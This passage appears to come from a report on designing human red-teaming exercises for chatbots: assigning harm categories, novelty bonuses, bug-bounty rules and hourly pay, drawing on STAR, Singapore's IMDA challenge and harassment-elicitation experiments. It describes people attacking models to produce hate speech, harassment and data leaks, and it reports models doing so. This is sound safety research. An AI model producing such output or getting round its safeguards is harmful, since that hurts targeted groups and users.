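An organiser can also require each message to include a randomly drawn word, such as "pharmacy" or "holiday", which pushes people towards situations they wouldn't have thought of. Or it can forbid the most common words from the first batch in the next. Both rules are easy to check automatically. But a required word can produce the same forced entries as the assigned types in *Learning from the Worst*, and people can get around a forbidden word with a synonym. The ban on templates was a stronger rule because it applied to the sentence pattern.

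### STAR: five parameters and 8,360 conversations

Weidinger and colleagues applied the full procedure to people attacking a chatbot. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, about 37 each. The conversations averaged 16 turns. The researchers paid the red-teamers for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

A program gave each red-teamer random values for up to five parameters:

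- the rule that the chatbot should break, from the company's safety policy;
- how hard to push, at a low, medium or high level;
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose freely before starting or took from random suggestions;
- a demographic group to target, if the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes.

The groups came from four race labels and three gender labels. The program could assign a single label or combine a race with male or female, for 15 groups in all. Weidinger and colleagues limited the combinations so that each would get enough conversations for a statistical test.

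The spread over these groups was fairly even, as the researchers intended, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The project assigned members of each target group to judge the conversations about that group, and it couldn't recruit enough participants from these three. Only 1.9% of the 313 participants, about six people, identified as non-binary. About 7% were Asian and 30% were male, so if the proportion of men was the same in every ethnic group, there were only about seven Asian men. An organiser that requires members of a group to cover that group's category has to recruit first for the groups with the fewest available people.

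The matching mattered for hate speech, where members of the target group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of conversations, compared with about 40% for other people. For stereotypes the difference was small and could easily have been chance. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, and if their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read their reasons and rated it too. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The number of successes in a cell therefore depends partly on who judges the conversations.

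Half the attacks on each group were meant to come from its own members. These broke the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for attacks by others, which is not a significant difference. The conversations broke any rule more often, at rates of 41% and 35%, so some of the failures fell outside the assigned category.

Using the grid, the researchers also found an effect that single labels would have missed. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, but a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the data significantly better. Further exploration suggested that the chatbot was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. This result is more tentative because the researchers looked through many combinations after collecting the data.

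### Did STAR cover more than open-ended red teaming?

Weidinger and colleagues claim improved coverage in their abstract. To support this, they compared STAR with conversations from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the 2023 DEF CON contest, taking up to 4,000 from each. They also included conversations that real users had flagged. They computed embeddings, flattened them onto a two-dimensional map and divided the map into 20 clusters, and reviewers named the theme of each cluster. None of the three red-teaming sets fully matched the flagged conversations.

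Their paper describes STAR's coverage on the map as an advantage in the results section and as similar to that of the other sets in the caption. The discussion concludes only that open-ended instructions did not give broader coverage. The table gives Shannon evenness, calculated from the number of conversations the paper reports in each cluster.

| Set | Largest themes | Share in the three largest clusters | Evenness over 20 clusters |
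|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% | 0.85 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% | 0.79 |
| STAR, 2024 | Bias about gender and race; racism; medicine | 56% | 0.76 |

By this measure STAR was the least even of the three. Some clusters are irrelevant to its aims because they contain maths questions, software or the model's refusals. But leaving out the six clusters whose labels describe only ordinary requests or refusals doesn't change the order. Evenness over the other 14 is 0.88 for DEF CON, 0.85 for Anthropic and 0.82 for STAR.

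The figures count against the claim that assignment broadens coverage. Assignment moved the work to the areas the organiser chose, but didn't spread it more evenly over everything the three exercises touched. This isn't a failure of the method, because the researchers meant to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes, and the largest clusters are in the areas they assigned. Evenness over the rules in the safety policy would be a fairer test, but the company doesn't disclose them all.

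The comparison also does not isolate the effect of assignment. The three exercises differed in their models, years, participants and pay. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment, and that differences in writing style may have affected the map. They also describe the DEF CON instructions as more open-ended than their own, but DEF CON contestants worked from a board of 21 set tasks. The most even set in the table, DEF CON's, therefore also came from an exercise with a list. Unlike STAR, DEF CON let people choose from the list and included tasks on subjects as far apart as maths and personal data.

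A proper test would randomly split the red-teamers in two, assign cells to one half, let the other half choose freely, and keep everything else the same.

### How narrowly to name the harm

An organiser who assigns harm categories still has to decide how specific to make them. The most direct evidence comes from simulations by Feffer and colleagues, who took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red-teamers, including those by Anthropic and Meta. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 sets. The broadest level named the domain, such as physical harm. The middle level named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific harm.

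An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each instruction set, and the researchers ran them all against five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Domain | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
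| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

In two of the three domains, success fell steadily as the instruction became more specific. Only psychological harm showed a recovery at the narrowest level. That accounts for the whole recovery in the combined figures, where very broad and very narrow instructions both appear to work better than those in between. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow instruction leaves an attacker fewer ideas to try, and that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals. On one heavily guarded model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at the broadest level to about 5% at the other two levels.

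The pattern depends on nine descriptions of harm, one for each domain and level, so the rise for psychological harm may have more to do with the particular harm at the narrowest level than with narrowness itself. The attackers were also models, and people may react differently because they get bored, draw on their own experience and interpret instructions loosely. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns with a stronger attacking model, but this doesn't show how people would behave. The experiment also measured success rather than coverage, and a broad instruction could raise the success rate by letting the attacker return to whatever works.

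In the study, the choice of domain changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model, at 1.31. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't, although the researchers didn't vary the examples independently of the rest of the text. A developer that describes fraud in one line and harassment with three examples can't conclude from a higher success rate on harassment that its model is weaker there. To compare cells in a quota scheme, a developer needs to give them all instructions of the same form and a similar level of detail.

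### Lists in recent public exercises

Some public exercises now assign categories too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which 457 people enrolled. The exercise set three scenarios: making a meal planner give harmful food advice, making a travel adviser give false information, and making a film guide reveal spoilers. Few people would choose spoilers if they could attack anything, so an organiser that cares about such minor failures has to assign them. A later exercise gave the best performers six risk categories and asked them to judge how useful the categories were. The paper gives no counts by category for either exercise.

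The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more detailed results. In late 2024, 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries looked for biased replies, both in English and in a regional language. They worked on four set categories (gender, geography or nationality, race or religion, and social class) and a fifth for biases unique to a country.

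Reviewers accepted 1,335 successes. Gender made up 26.1% of them, race and religion 22.8%, geography 22.6%, class 19.0% and the unique biases 9.5%. The evenness of these shares is 0.97. This can't be compared with the much lower figures for the three sets in the STAR comparison, because it is based on five planned categories and the STAR figures are based on 20 themes found afterwards. IMDA had no group without assigned categories, so the evenness may partly reflect how easily these models gave biased replies of every kind. Red-teamers got 86% of the successes with a single message.

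The scoring encouraged breadth less than it appears to. A success in one message earned three points. Teams got five extra points for succeeding in four of the five categories, and another five for every five successes within one category. Ten one-message successes spread evenly over the categories would therefore earn 35 points, while ten in the same category would earn 40. These totals leave out a separate bonus for unique attempts, which both teams might earn. An organiser that wants breadth should make the bonus for a new category larger than the bonus for further successes in an old one, or cap the successes it rewards in each.

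Assigning languages exposed a weakness that an English-only exercise would have missed. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attacks. IMDA warns that this partly reflects how well the participants spoke each language. The report also doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, so failure rates can't be calculated.

A second exercise, with more than 80 people from 14 countries, tested whether applications leak confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven set challenges in English and regional languages, with points based on how often contestants solved each one. Such scoring usually gives more points for challenges that few people solve, so the organiser doesn't have to guess the difficulty beforehand. Each country had separate prizes for regional languages, so someone working in Khmer competed only with other Cambodians.

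### What a list leaves out

Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't mention. A full grid can make this problem harder to notice, because 100% coverage means only that testers covered the organiser's own list. Kennedy and colleagues describe a related criticism, that in-house red teaming favours the developer's categories over those users might come up with.

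The Singapore exercise shows that coverage depends heavily on who writes the list of categories. IMDA began with nine, based on an American test for bias, and held workshops where the experts voted on the most pressing ones for their countries. The Indian participants put caste first and the South Koreans put physical appearance in their top three, although neither was among the original nine. But votes on priorities tend to drop harms that affect small groups. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, and neither became a category of its own.

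Letting people choose what to test also leaves gaps. In Anthropic's open-ended exercise, nobody asked for harmful code, which one line on a list would have covered. A list misses harms that its writers didn't think of, while open exploration also misses harms that people know about but don't feel like pursuing.

Assignment may also waste experts' knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that specialists could find it harder to use their expertise within a fixed instruction, and suggest offering them the parameters as starting points. A toxicologist told to pose as a student looking for entertainment may do worse than one who can follow her own suspicions. No experiment in these sources measures the size of this loss. A compromise would be to fix the harm category and let the expert choose everything else, which would still give the organiser a count for each category.

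People can also keep only so much in mind during a conversation. STAR's designers stopped at five parameters and never combined more than two demographic labels because they expected more to overload people, but they didn't test where the limit lies. Red teaming is tiring even with a simple brief. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made an average of 4.1 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated effort highest, at 8.4, compared with 7.0 for mental demand. The study didn't include a more complicated task, so its results don't establish how much each additional parameter adds to the workload. An organiser can check the effect of extra parameters in a pilot by comparing how often people follow every part of an instruction with two parameters and with five.

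To find harms missing from the category list, developers usually reserve part of the budget for attempts without an assigned category. The rarer the harm they want to find, the larger the reserve needs to be. If 1% of open attempts would uncover a particular unlisted harm, 100 attempts have about a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have about a 5% chance. Adding 300 open attempts to an exercise with 4,800 assigned conversations would increase its size by about 6%.

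This calculation assumes that somebody will think of the harm, which didn't happen with harmful code at Anthropic. The reserve is therefore more useful if it goes to people unlike those who wrote the list. For example, Singapore's category for unique biases let experts from each country pursue biases that the organisers hadn't named, and it produced 9.5% of the successes, or about 127. A new harm found in the reserve should get its own quota in the next round, because one success in an open attempt isn't enough to estimate how often the model fails.

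## Does a bonus for novelty produce more varied failures?

Quotas can miss harms that nobody listed, and they let red-teamers submit similar attempts within a category. A novelty bonus might help with both problems, because nobody has to specify in advance which results earn it.

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, April 2024) proposed paying red-teamers more for more harmful model replies and for more novel messages or replies. The three economists expected this to coordinate large numbers of people who can't see one another's work, because each discovery would reduce the reward for further discoveries of the same kind. Separate validators would judge the replies, so that no red-teamer rated her own success.

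The same economists then tested the idea on 1,075 people in two experiments, registering their predictions before they collected the data. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026) reports that in both experiments, people on the novelty bonus got less harassment out of a chatbot than people who earned a bonus for harassment alone, and the replies they got were no more novel on average.

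### The task and the two scores

The economists recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, an online panel for research studies. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see potentially harmful material. After answering five questions about the rules, each participant held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model from 2023, and tried to make it produce harassing text. They could choose any topic and approach. The economists picked this model for its loose safeguards because they could not have measured differences with a model that almost never failed.

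As each reply arrived, an OpenAI moderation classifier rated how harassing it was from 0 to 1. Software also rated the reply's novelty on the same scale by comparing it with earlier replies to everyone in the same experimental group. If one participant had already got the model to insult a group of people in the style of a social media post, another such post would score low for novelty, while harassment in the form of a chant would score high.

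Replies within a chat didn't count against one another, so a participant could improve on a promising reply without lowering her own score. But her first chat did count against her second, so the score also discouraged her from repeating herself. Each chat earned one bonus, for its best reply, and the screen marked the best reply so far.

The economists randomly assigned people to two groups and paid everyone a fixed amount plus a bonus. The harm-only group saw the harassment score, and their bonus was proportional to it. The novelty group saw both the harassment and novelty scores, and their bonus was proportional to the product of the two. The software also recorded novelty for the harm-only group, without showing it, so the economists could compare the groups on both scores.

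### What a familiar reply and a new one earned

In April, the novelty group's bonus was multiplied by a novelty score between 0 and 1, so they earned less than the harm-only group for the same reply, which might have made them try less hard. In July, the economists rescaled the score to run from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much for the same reply. They reasoned that if the results were similar under both scales, the level of pay probably wasn't the cause.

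The table shows what share of the full bonus two invented replies would earn. Walter gives the range of the July scale but not its formula, so the last column assumes that the economists added 1 to the novelty score.

| Reply | Harm-only pay | Novelty pay, April | Novelty pay, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and severe (harm 0.9, novelty 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| New but milder (harm 0.5, novelty 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

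In April, the new reply earned nearly three times as much as the familiar one. In July, the familiar reply earned about a third more, so a red-teamer who could produce either would have chosen it, as she would if her pay depended only on harm.

Small improvements in novelty also paid less in July. At the same level of harassment, raising the novelty score from 0.35, about the average, to 0.45 would have increased the bonus by 29% in April and by 7% in July. The July experiment thus raised pay but weakened the incentive to look for something new. Because the economists changed both at once, the two experiments are harder to compare than they intended.

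### Less harassment and no more novelty

The economists multiplied each reply's harassment score by its novelty score and called the product novelty-weighted harassment. They took the highest product from each chat and averaged these over each participant's three chats. They had predicted a higher average in the novelty group.

| Average score | April, harm-only | April, novelty | July, harm-only | July, novelty |
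|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Product of the two | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Harassment was 28% lower in the novelty group in April and 22% lower in July, while novelty was almost the same in both groups. The product of the two was therefore also lower, by 22% and 19%. The way the economists chose the replies can't explain this, because they picked exactly the reply for which the novelty group earned its bonus in April, and the harm-only group had no reason to aim for such a reply.

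To test whether chance could produce gaps this large, the economists reshuffled the group labels many times and counted how often an equally large gap appeared. For harassment, one appeared in 0.5% of the reshuffles in April and 1.6% in July. For the product, the figures were 5.0% and 7.4%. Walter describes the drop in the product as significant in both experiments, but the July figure is above the usual 5% threshold. Counting only gaps in favour of the harm-only group gives 2.5% and 3.7%, but the economists had predicted a gap in the other direction, so it is fairer to count gaps in both directions. The evidence is stronger for the drop in harassment, which appeared in two separate samples.

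Because novelty scores depend on the order of the replies, the economists also measured how far each reply was from the average embedding of its group's finished set, which doesn't depend on order. The novelty group's replies were slightly farther from their average, at 0.888 against 0.882 in April and 0.885 against 0.880 in July, but chance could easily explain gaps this small. When the economists multiplied this distance by the harassment score, the novelty group was still well behind.

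They also looked at the last replies in each experiment, because by then one more reply hardly changes the pool. Among the last 15% in April, the average product was 0.041 in the novelty group and 0.112 in the harm-only group. In July it was 0.084 in the novelty group and 0.106 in the harm-only group, a difference that could be due to chance, and among the last 5% the groups were nearly level. The July evidence against the bonus is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

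The bonus changed what people wrote only slightly. With it, participants' messages were on average 0.3% farther from the centre of their group's set in April and 0.2% farther in July. The centres of the two groups' messages were also apart by about 5% of the typical distance between a message and its own group's centre. The economists found these differences too consistent to be chance, but the replies didn't become correspondingly more varied. The gain is therefore somewhat useful for a set of test messages, but almost useless for training a classifier on replies.

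### Why did the bonus backfire?

Lower effort may have contributed to the April result, but it can't be the whole explanation if message and word counts measure effort well. In April, the novelty group sent 8.5 messages per chat, against 9.3 in the harm-only group, and wrote 111 words against 130. In July, when the novelty group could earn more, the two groups sent almost the same number of messages and neither wrote clearly more than the other, but the novelty group still got less harassment out of the model.

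Walter and his co-authors think participants couldn't pursue two goals at once. They had a language model sort the chats by approach. Most people in both groups used approaches that did moderately well, with average harassment scores between about 0.19 and 0.35 in April, while two less common approaches averaged around 0.5. The novelty group did worse than the harm-only group even when it used the same approach, which fits the idea that the second goal distracted people from the first.

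However, nobody measured attention or mental effort directly, and people chose their own approaches, so the people who chose a given approach may have differed in skill between the two groups. The novelty group also tried fewer approaches per chat (2.8 against 3.2 in April and 3.0 against 3.2 in July), whereas a bonus that made people explore more should have raised that number.

Another possibility is that participants had little control over the novelty score. Average novelty varied little between approaches, from 0.33 to 0.43. Proofreading experiments by Ho and colleagues suggested that a bonus works when extra effort improves the result. A participant who saw a novelty score of 0.2 learned that her reply resembled an earlier one, but she couldn't see it or find out which topics nobody had tried. She might have made another ten attempts without knowing whether she was getting closer to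 something new.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of paying for novelty from the effect of showing a novelty score. The novelty group saw a second score on the screen, read longer instructions and earned its bonus by a different formula. A third group that saw the novelty score but earned its bonus for harassment alone would have shown whether the extra information was enough to distract people.

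### What happened among the harmful replies

Most of the damage came from replies that were hardly harassing, which were more common in the novelty group. The economists therefore repeated the comparison using only replies above a minimum harassment score, and tried four different minimums in each experiment.

| Replies with harassment of at least | April, harm-only | April, novelty | July, harm-only | July, novelty |
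|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.398 | 0.376 | 0.391 |
| 0.25 | 0.390 | 0.415 | 0.391 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| 0.75 | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.417 | 0.439 |

The table shows average novelty scores, which were higher for the novelty group in all eight comparisons. Only the gap at a minimum score of 0.75 in April was small enough to be due to chance. The product of harassment and novelty was also higher in the novelty group at the three lower minimum scores in April, but in July it was clearly higher only at 0.75.

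These gains are small, mostly between 2% and 6%, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the main results. Random assignment made the groups comparable at first, but the minimum score removed more replies from one group than from the other. If the bonus confused the less able participants most, the replies that remained in the novelty group came from better red-teamers, who might have found more novel replies without any bonus. The comparison also counts replies instead of people, so a few busy participants could have a large effect on it.

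Skill made a much bigger difference than the bonus. The economists split each group at the median bonus and found that the upper half had produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. Splitting people by their results exaggerates the gap, since someone who had one lucky chat lands in the upper half. But if skill mattered as much as this suggests, a developer would gain more from choosing good red-teamers than from adjusting the formula. The bonus didn't work better for skilled people either, because the novelty group never overtook the harm-only group in either half.

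### Did the bonus make failures cheaper?

The economists also plotted the running total of novelty-weighted harassment against the running total of bonus payments. For the same amount paid in bonuses, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment than the harm-only group in April and less in July.

In their unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) treat the April curve as partly good news because novelty pay delivered similar value for less money. Walter later attributes the April advantage to the cap on the novelty group's pay, but he still thinks the July curve confirms that the bonus makes red teaming less cost-effective.

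Both curves mostly reflect the payment formulas. Suppose a reply scores 0.6 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty, which gives a novelty-weighted harassment score of 0.18. If the full bonus is £1, the developer pays 60 pence for the reply under harm-only pay, 18 pence under the April formula and 78 pence under the July formula. Novelty-weighted harassment per pound is then 0.30, 1.00 and 0.23. The April figure is always 1.00 because the developer pays directly for novelty-weighted harassment. Under the July formula, a reply always costs more than under harm-only pay unless its novelty is zero. The curves would have been in the same order even if the two groups had produced identical replies.

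The curves also leave out the fixed payment that everyone received, so they don't show whether the bonus saves money. The evidence that the bonus harmed the work comes from the average scores.

### How far the result carries

The experiments covered one harm, harassment, so the novelty bonus could reward only a new target, topic or style. The main attraction of such a bonus is that it could draw people away from a crowded category of harm, such as harassment, to one that nobody has tried, such as fraud. It might do more in an exercise that covers many harms, but no experiment of this kind has tested that with human red-teamers.

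The target was also far weaker than the chatbots that people use in 2026. Even so, the average harassment score was only about 0.2, so many participants had trouble getting any harassment. A stronger model would make this harder, and a novelty bonus is of little use to someone who can't yet produce a failure. Professional red-teamers might cope better with two goals, since eliciting harassment would take less of their attention, and they might know how to respond to a low novelty score. Researchers also reward attacking models for novelty, but such a model can learn what earns a high score over thousands of attempts, whereas each participant here had three chats.

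The automatic classifier may have exaggerated the drop in harassment. It probably recognises plain insults more reliably than harassment in an unusual form, such as a joke. If so, it would give the novelty group lower scores for the replies that the bonus was meant to encourage. The economists acknowledge that what the classifier counts as harassment may differ from what a policymaker cares about, but they did not have people check its scores.

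The novelty calculation also had a problem, because the software compared each reply with all earlier replies in the group, including harmless ones. If someone had chatted politely with the model about football, a reply harassing a football fan might score as less novel, even though no earlier participant had found that failure. A developer that wants varied failures should compare each new failure only with the failures it has already accepted.

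Pool size also matters. In July, the harm-only group sent roughly 8,400 messages and the novelty group about 7,600, so the harm-only group's later replies were compared with more earlier ones. This alone might account for the novelty group's tiny lead of 0.004 in that experiment.

### Paying for originality in other creative work

Economists who study creative work have also found that paying for originality doesn't reliably produce it. *Incentives and Creativity in Groups* (Sarrazin, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 480 people in groups of three invented two-word clues for a target word, and another 160 people tried to guess the word. Sarrazin used embeddings to measure a clue's originality as its distance in meaning from the target word. Some groups competed for a bonus for the most original clues, others for the most clues or for the clues that led to the quickest guesses.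 The rest received a flat payment.

The bonus for originality did not make the clues more original, but the bonus for quantity did. The quantity bonus also produced the most clues that were both useful and original. Sarrazin suggests that people didn't know what would count as original, while those who had to keep producing clues explored more widely. Participants in the red-teaming experiments at least saw a score after each reply, but they may have been just as unsure how to raise it.

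Laske, Römer and Schröder, in *Piece-Rate Incentives and Idea Generation*, similarly found that paying individuals a fixed price for any idea did at least as well as paying a price that also depended on how good or original the idea was. Kachelmeier and colleagues, in a small 2008 experiment that Sarrazin cites, found that adding a reward for creativity to a reward for quantity reduced total output without making it more creative.

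A developer can't simply copy this and pay for quantity, because red-teamers can earn the money by reusing templates, as some of Anthropic's crowd workers did. It would have to reject near-copies, which again requires a way to measure similarity. But a rule that near-copies earn nothing is much easier to follow than a score from 0 to 1 that changes with every reply.

Other studies support the idea that two rewards can interfere with each other. According to Walter's summary, Speckbacher and Wiernsperger (2024) found that people gave up some novelty or usefulness when they were rewarded for both. Charness and Grieco found that money increased creativity only in closed tasks, which have a specific goal, and not in open tasks, which don't. Red teaming is somewhere in between, since the goal is clear but there are many ways to reach it. Studies of other in-between tasks have found large gains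 from bonuses, so the type of task alone doesn't explain why this bonus backfired.

*How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (2012) compared a flat fee, a payment per result and a tournament in an experiment with a word task. All three led to very similar work, and most of the differences came from individual skill. This matches the gap between the upper and lower halves in the red-teaming experiments.

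Sarrazin also found that when groups revised their clues and chose one to submit, they systematically dropped the most original ones, even when they were competing for originality. If reviewers of red-teaming results do the same, they may reject strange failures that don't look like the examples in their instructions, and a better bonus would not prevent this.

### Bounties that pay only the first reporter

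Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, commonly pay only the first person who reports a given flaw. This is the simplest novelty bonus, with a score of 1 for a new flaw and 0 for a known one. The programmes' terms also set a quality floor by defining which flaws qualify.

Suppose a programme pays $1,000 for each new flaw, and ten people are looking for an obvious one that takes two hours to find. If each is equally likely to be the first to report it, each can expect to earn $100 for two hours' work, or $50 an hour. An obscure flaw that takes eight hours to find and that nobody else is looking for brings $125 an hour. If the programme paid everyone who reported the obvious flaw, that flaw would bring $500 an hour, and red-teamers would have no financial reason to look for the obscure one.

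This only works if a red-teamer can guess what other people are looking for. She usually can't see earlier reports, so she may spend eight hours on a flaw that somebody reported the day before. The rule also encourages people to rush in thin reports to be first. Intense competition may also make the work less original. A field experiment by Gross (2020), cited by Sarrazin, found the most original work under moderate competition and less of it when competition was intense or absent.

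The rule suits a developer that wants a list of flaws to fix. It works less well for building training data, because a classifier needs many examples of each kind of failure and red-teamers would be paid only for the first.

A programme can also pay for every valid report and multiply the reward for unusual ones. The arithmetic is then similar to that of the July experiment. As with prices for hard categories, the multiplier has to make up for the extra time, so a 50% bonus isn't enough for a new kind of flaw that takes twice as long to find.

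In a study of bug bounties that Walter cites, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that higher rewards shifted effort towards more valuable targets. This supports paying more for neglected harm categories. It is weaker evidence about novelty bonuses, because bounty hunters know the reward for a target before they start, but red-teamers learn their novelty score only after the model has replied.

### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

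Walter recommends setting a quality floor before introducing a novelty bonus. Without a floor, people could earn more by moving to milder replies. Under the April formula, a reply with a harassment score of 0.3 and a novelty score of 0.5 earned 0.15 of the bonus, while a severe but familiar one (0.9 and 0.1) earned 0.09. With a floor of 0.5 on the harassment score, the mild reply would earn nothing. A floor also lets participants ignore novelty until they have a reply that qualifies.

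No one in the experiments was paid under such a rule. The only direct evidence for it is the economists' later comparison among harmful replies, which the difference in skill may distort. A company experiment described in IZA's *How to make your employees creative* offers some encouragement. Employees were rewarded for ideas only if the ideas were good enough to use, and they concentrated on fewer ideas with more potential. Sarrazin adds that more employees took part, so the total number of ideas stayed the same. However, that reward had no novelty component.

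A floor would also leave many red-teamers without a bonus. The replies the economists counted in April's harm-only group had an average harassment score of 0.222, so at most 44% of them could have scored 0.5 or higher. A developer that sets a floor should therefore also pay a decent fixed fee.

Another proposal, from Walter, is to show red-teamers which areas are still empty, either with a map of the replies collected so far or by suggesting topics that few people have tried. A single novelty score doesn't give them this information. If everyone saw the same map, they might all rush to the same gap, so the software should send different people to different gaps. An area may also be empty because the model doesn't fail there, so the map would have to include unsuccessful attacks. Randomly assigning people to harm categories, as in the STAR exercise, is a simple version of the same idea, but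 no experiment has compared it with a novelty bonus.

Rehse and colleagues also suggest pursuing the two goals in separate phases. People would first explore widely, and the organiser would then ask them to work on the most promising areas. The organiser could pay a flat rate in the first phase, so that nobody loses money on failed attempts, and a bonus for severe failures in the second. Sarrazin cites innovation research by Azoulay and colleagues (2011) and by Ederer and Manso (2013) in which people explored more when they were not penalised for early failure and were rewarded for later success. Nobody has tested the two-phase scheme with red-teamers in a controlled experiment, and a single session of about 35 minutes is hardly long enough for both phases.

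The last remedy deals with the dependence on order. The developer would pay for a reply's marginal contribution, which is how much the finished collection gains from it, instead of its distance from earlier replies. Suppose Ann and Ben submit the same kind of failure and Carla submits a different kind. If the collection's value is the number of kinds it contains, it is worth 2. Payment by order of arrival gives Ann 1, Ben nothing and Carla 1, but Ben would have received Ann's share if he had submitted first.

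If the developer paid each person the value lost by removing their submission, Ann and Ben would each receive nothing, because the other's submission would remain. Yet the collection needs one of the two. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, solves this by averaging each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival. Ann and Ben would then receive 0.5 each and Carla 1, which adds up to the full value of 2.

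This is fairer, but a red-teamer can't know what she has earned until the exercise ends, because a later copy reduces the value of her submission. She would lose the immediate feedback the Prolific participants had, and she might reasonably want a higher fixed fee for the uncertainty. She would also have a reason to hide her discoveries from other red-teamers. None of the experiments on red-teamers has paid people this way.

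## What changes when experts are paid by the hour?

A developer can pay red-teamers by the hour instead of per failure. A red-teamer then earns as much in an hour that produces nothing as in one that produces twelve failures. She loses no money by working on a hard harm category or following a hunch that leads nowhere, and has no financial reason to repeat an easy attack. But she also earns the same if she barely tries, so the developer needs another way to check her effort.

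Hourly pay makes the biggest difference when some failures take much longer to find than others. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker's team needs about 5 hours to get past a model's safeguards against a narrow class of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A scheme that pays only for successes would have to pay about thirty times as much for the biological failure to equalise hourly earnings, and it would need a new price whenever the developer improved its safeguards. A developer that pays by the hour doesn't have to guess these prices.

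An organization that pays red-teamers by the hour takes on the risk that they find nothing, but it can still learn from that result. If failures turned up at random, once every 5 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 20 hours would be e^−4, or about 2%. Twenty hours of real effort without a failure are therefore good evidence that this red-teamer would need more than 5 hours on average to find one. A red-teamer who made no effort would also report no failures, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well effort is checked.

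### Checking effort without counting successes

A developer that pays red-teamers by the hour has to judge the work itself. If it rehired the people with the most successes, red-teamers who wanted more work would return to the easy categories, just as they would under success-only pay.

OpenAI asks its external red-teamers to document their findings, usually in a set format. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), these reports commonly include the messages and replies, the kind of harm, a risk level and notes on how the red-teamer chose it. A developer that pays by the hour should also ask which approaches failed and why the red-teamer gave up on them, since those hours would otherwise go unrecorded.

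A reviewer can then read a sample of the conversations. Suppose a red-teamer submits 40, and 8 are careless. A reviewer who reads 10 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 8. The reviewer should judge whether the red-teamer responded to what the model wrote and changed her approach when it wasn't working, separately from whether the model failed.

The threat of not rehiring a red-teamer works only if the job is worth keeping. Suppose coasting through a ten-hour job would save her effort she values at $200, but the developer would certainly notice and not rehire her. If the next job pays $300 more than she could earn elsewhere in the same time, she does better to work properly. If it pays only the going rate, losing it costs her nothing. Economists call above-market pay offered for this reason an efficiency wage.

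Red-teamers who hope to be rehired also have a reason to please the developer. This makes them less independent, and Ahmad and colleagues count independence among the benefits of external red teaming because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues noted that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while external teams that might do so often lack the power to enforce it. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour in a model, but none led to a decision not to release it. A developer could reduce red-teamers' incentive to please it by letting an outside organisation choose and rehire them.

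### Work that suits hourly pay

Rare failures are the clearest case. Crowd workers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. If a failure takes 5 hours to find on average and turns up at random, a 50-minute session has about a 15% chance of finding it. For a failure that takes 10 minutes, the chance is over 99%. Short sessions would therefore make the model look much more resistant to the rarer failure than a patient attacker would find it. The real chance of finding that failure is probably below 15%, because people learn from earlier attempts on a difficult target and have to start again if the session ends.

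Hourly pay also suits long conversations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's in-house team held long conversations while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. The harm in such a conversation may lie in its overall effect on the user, but a red-teamer paid only for successes would earn more by pushing for one plainly dangerous sentence, submitting it and starting again.

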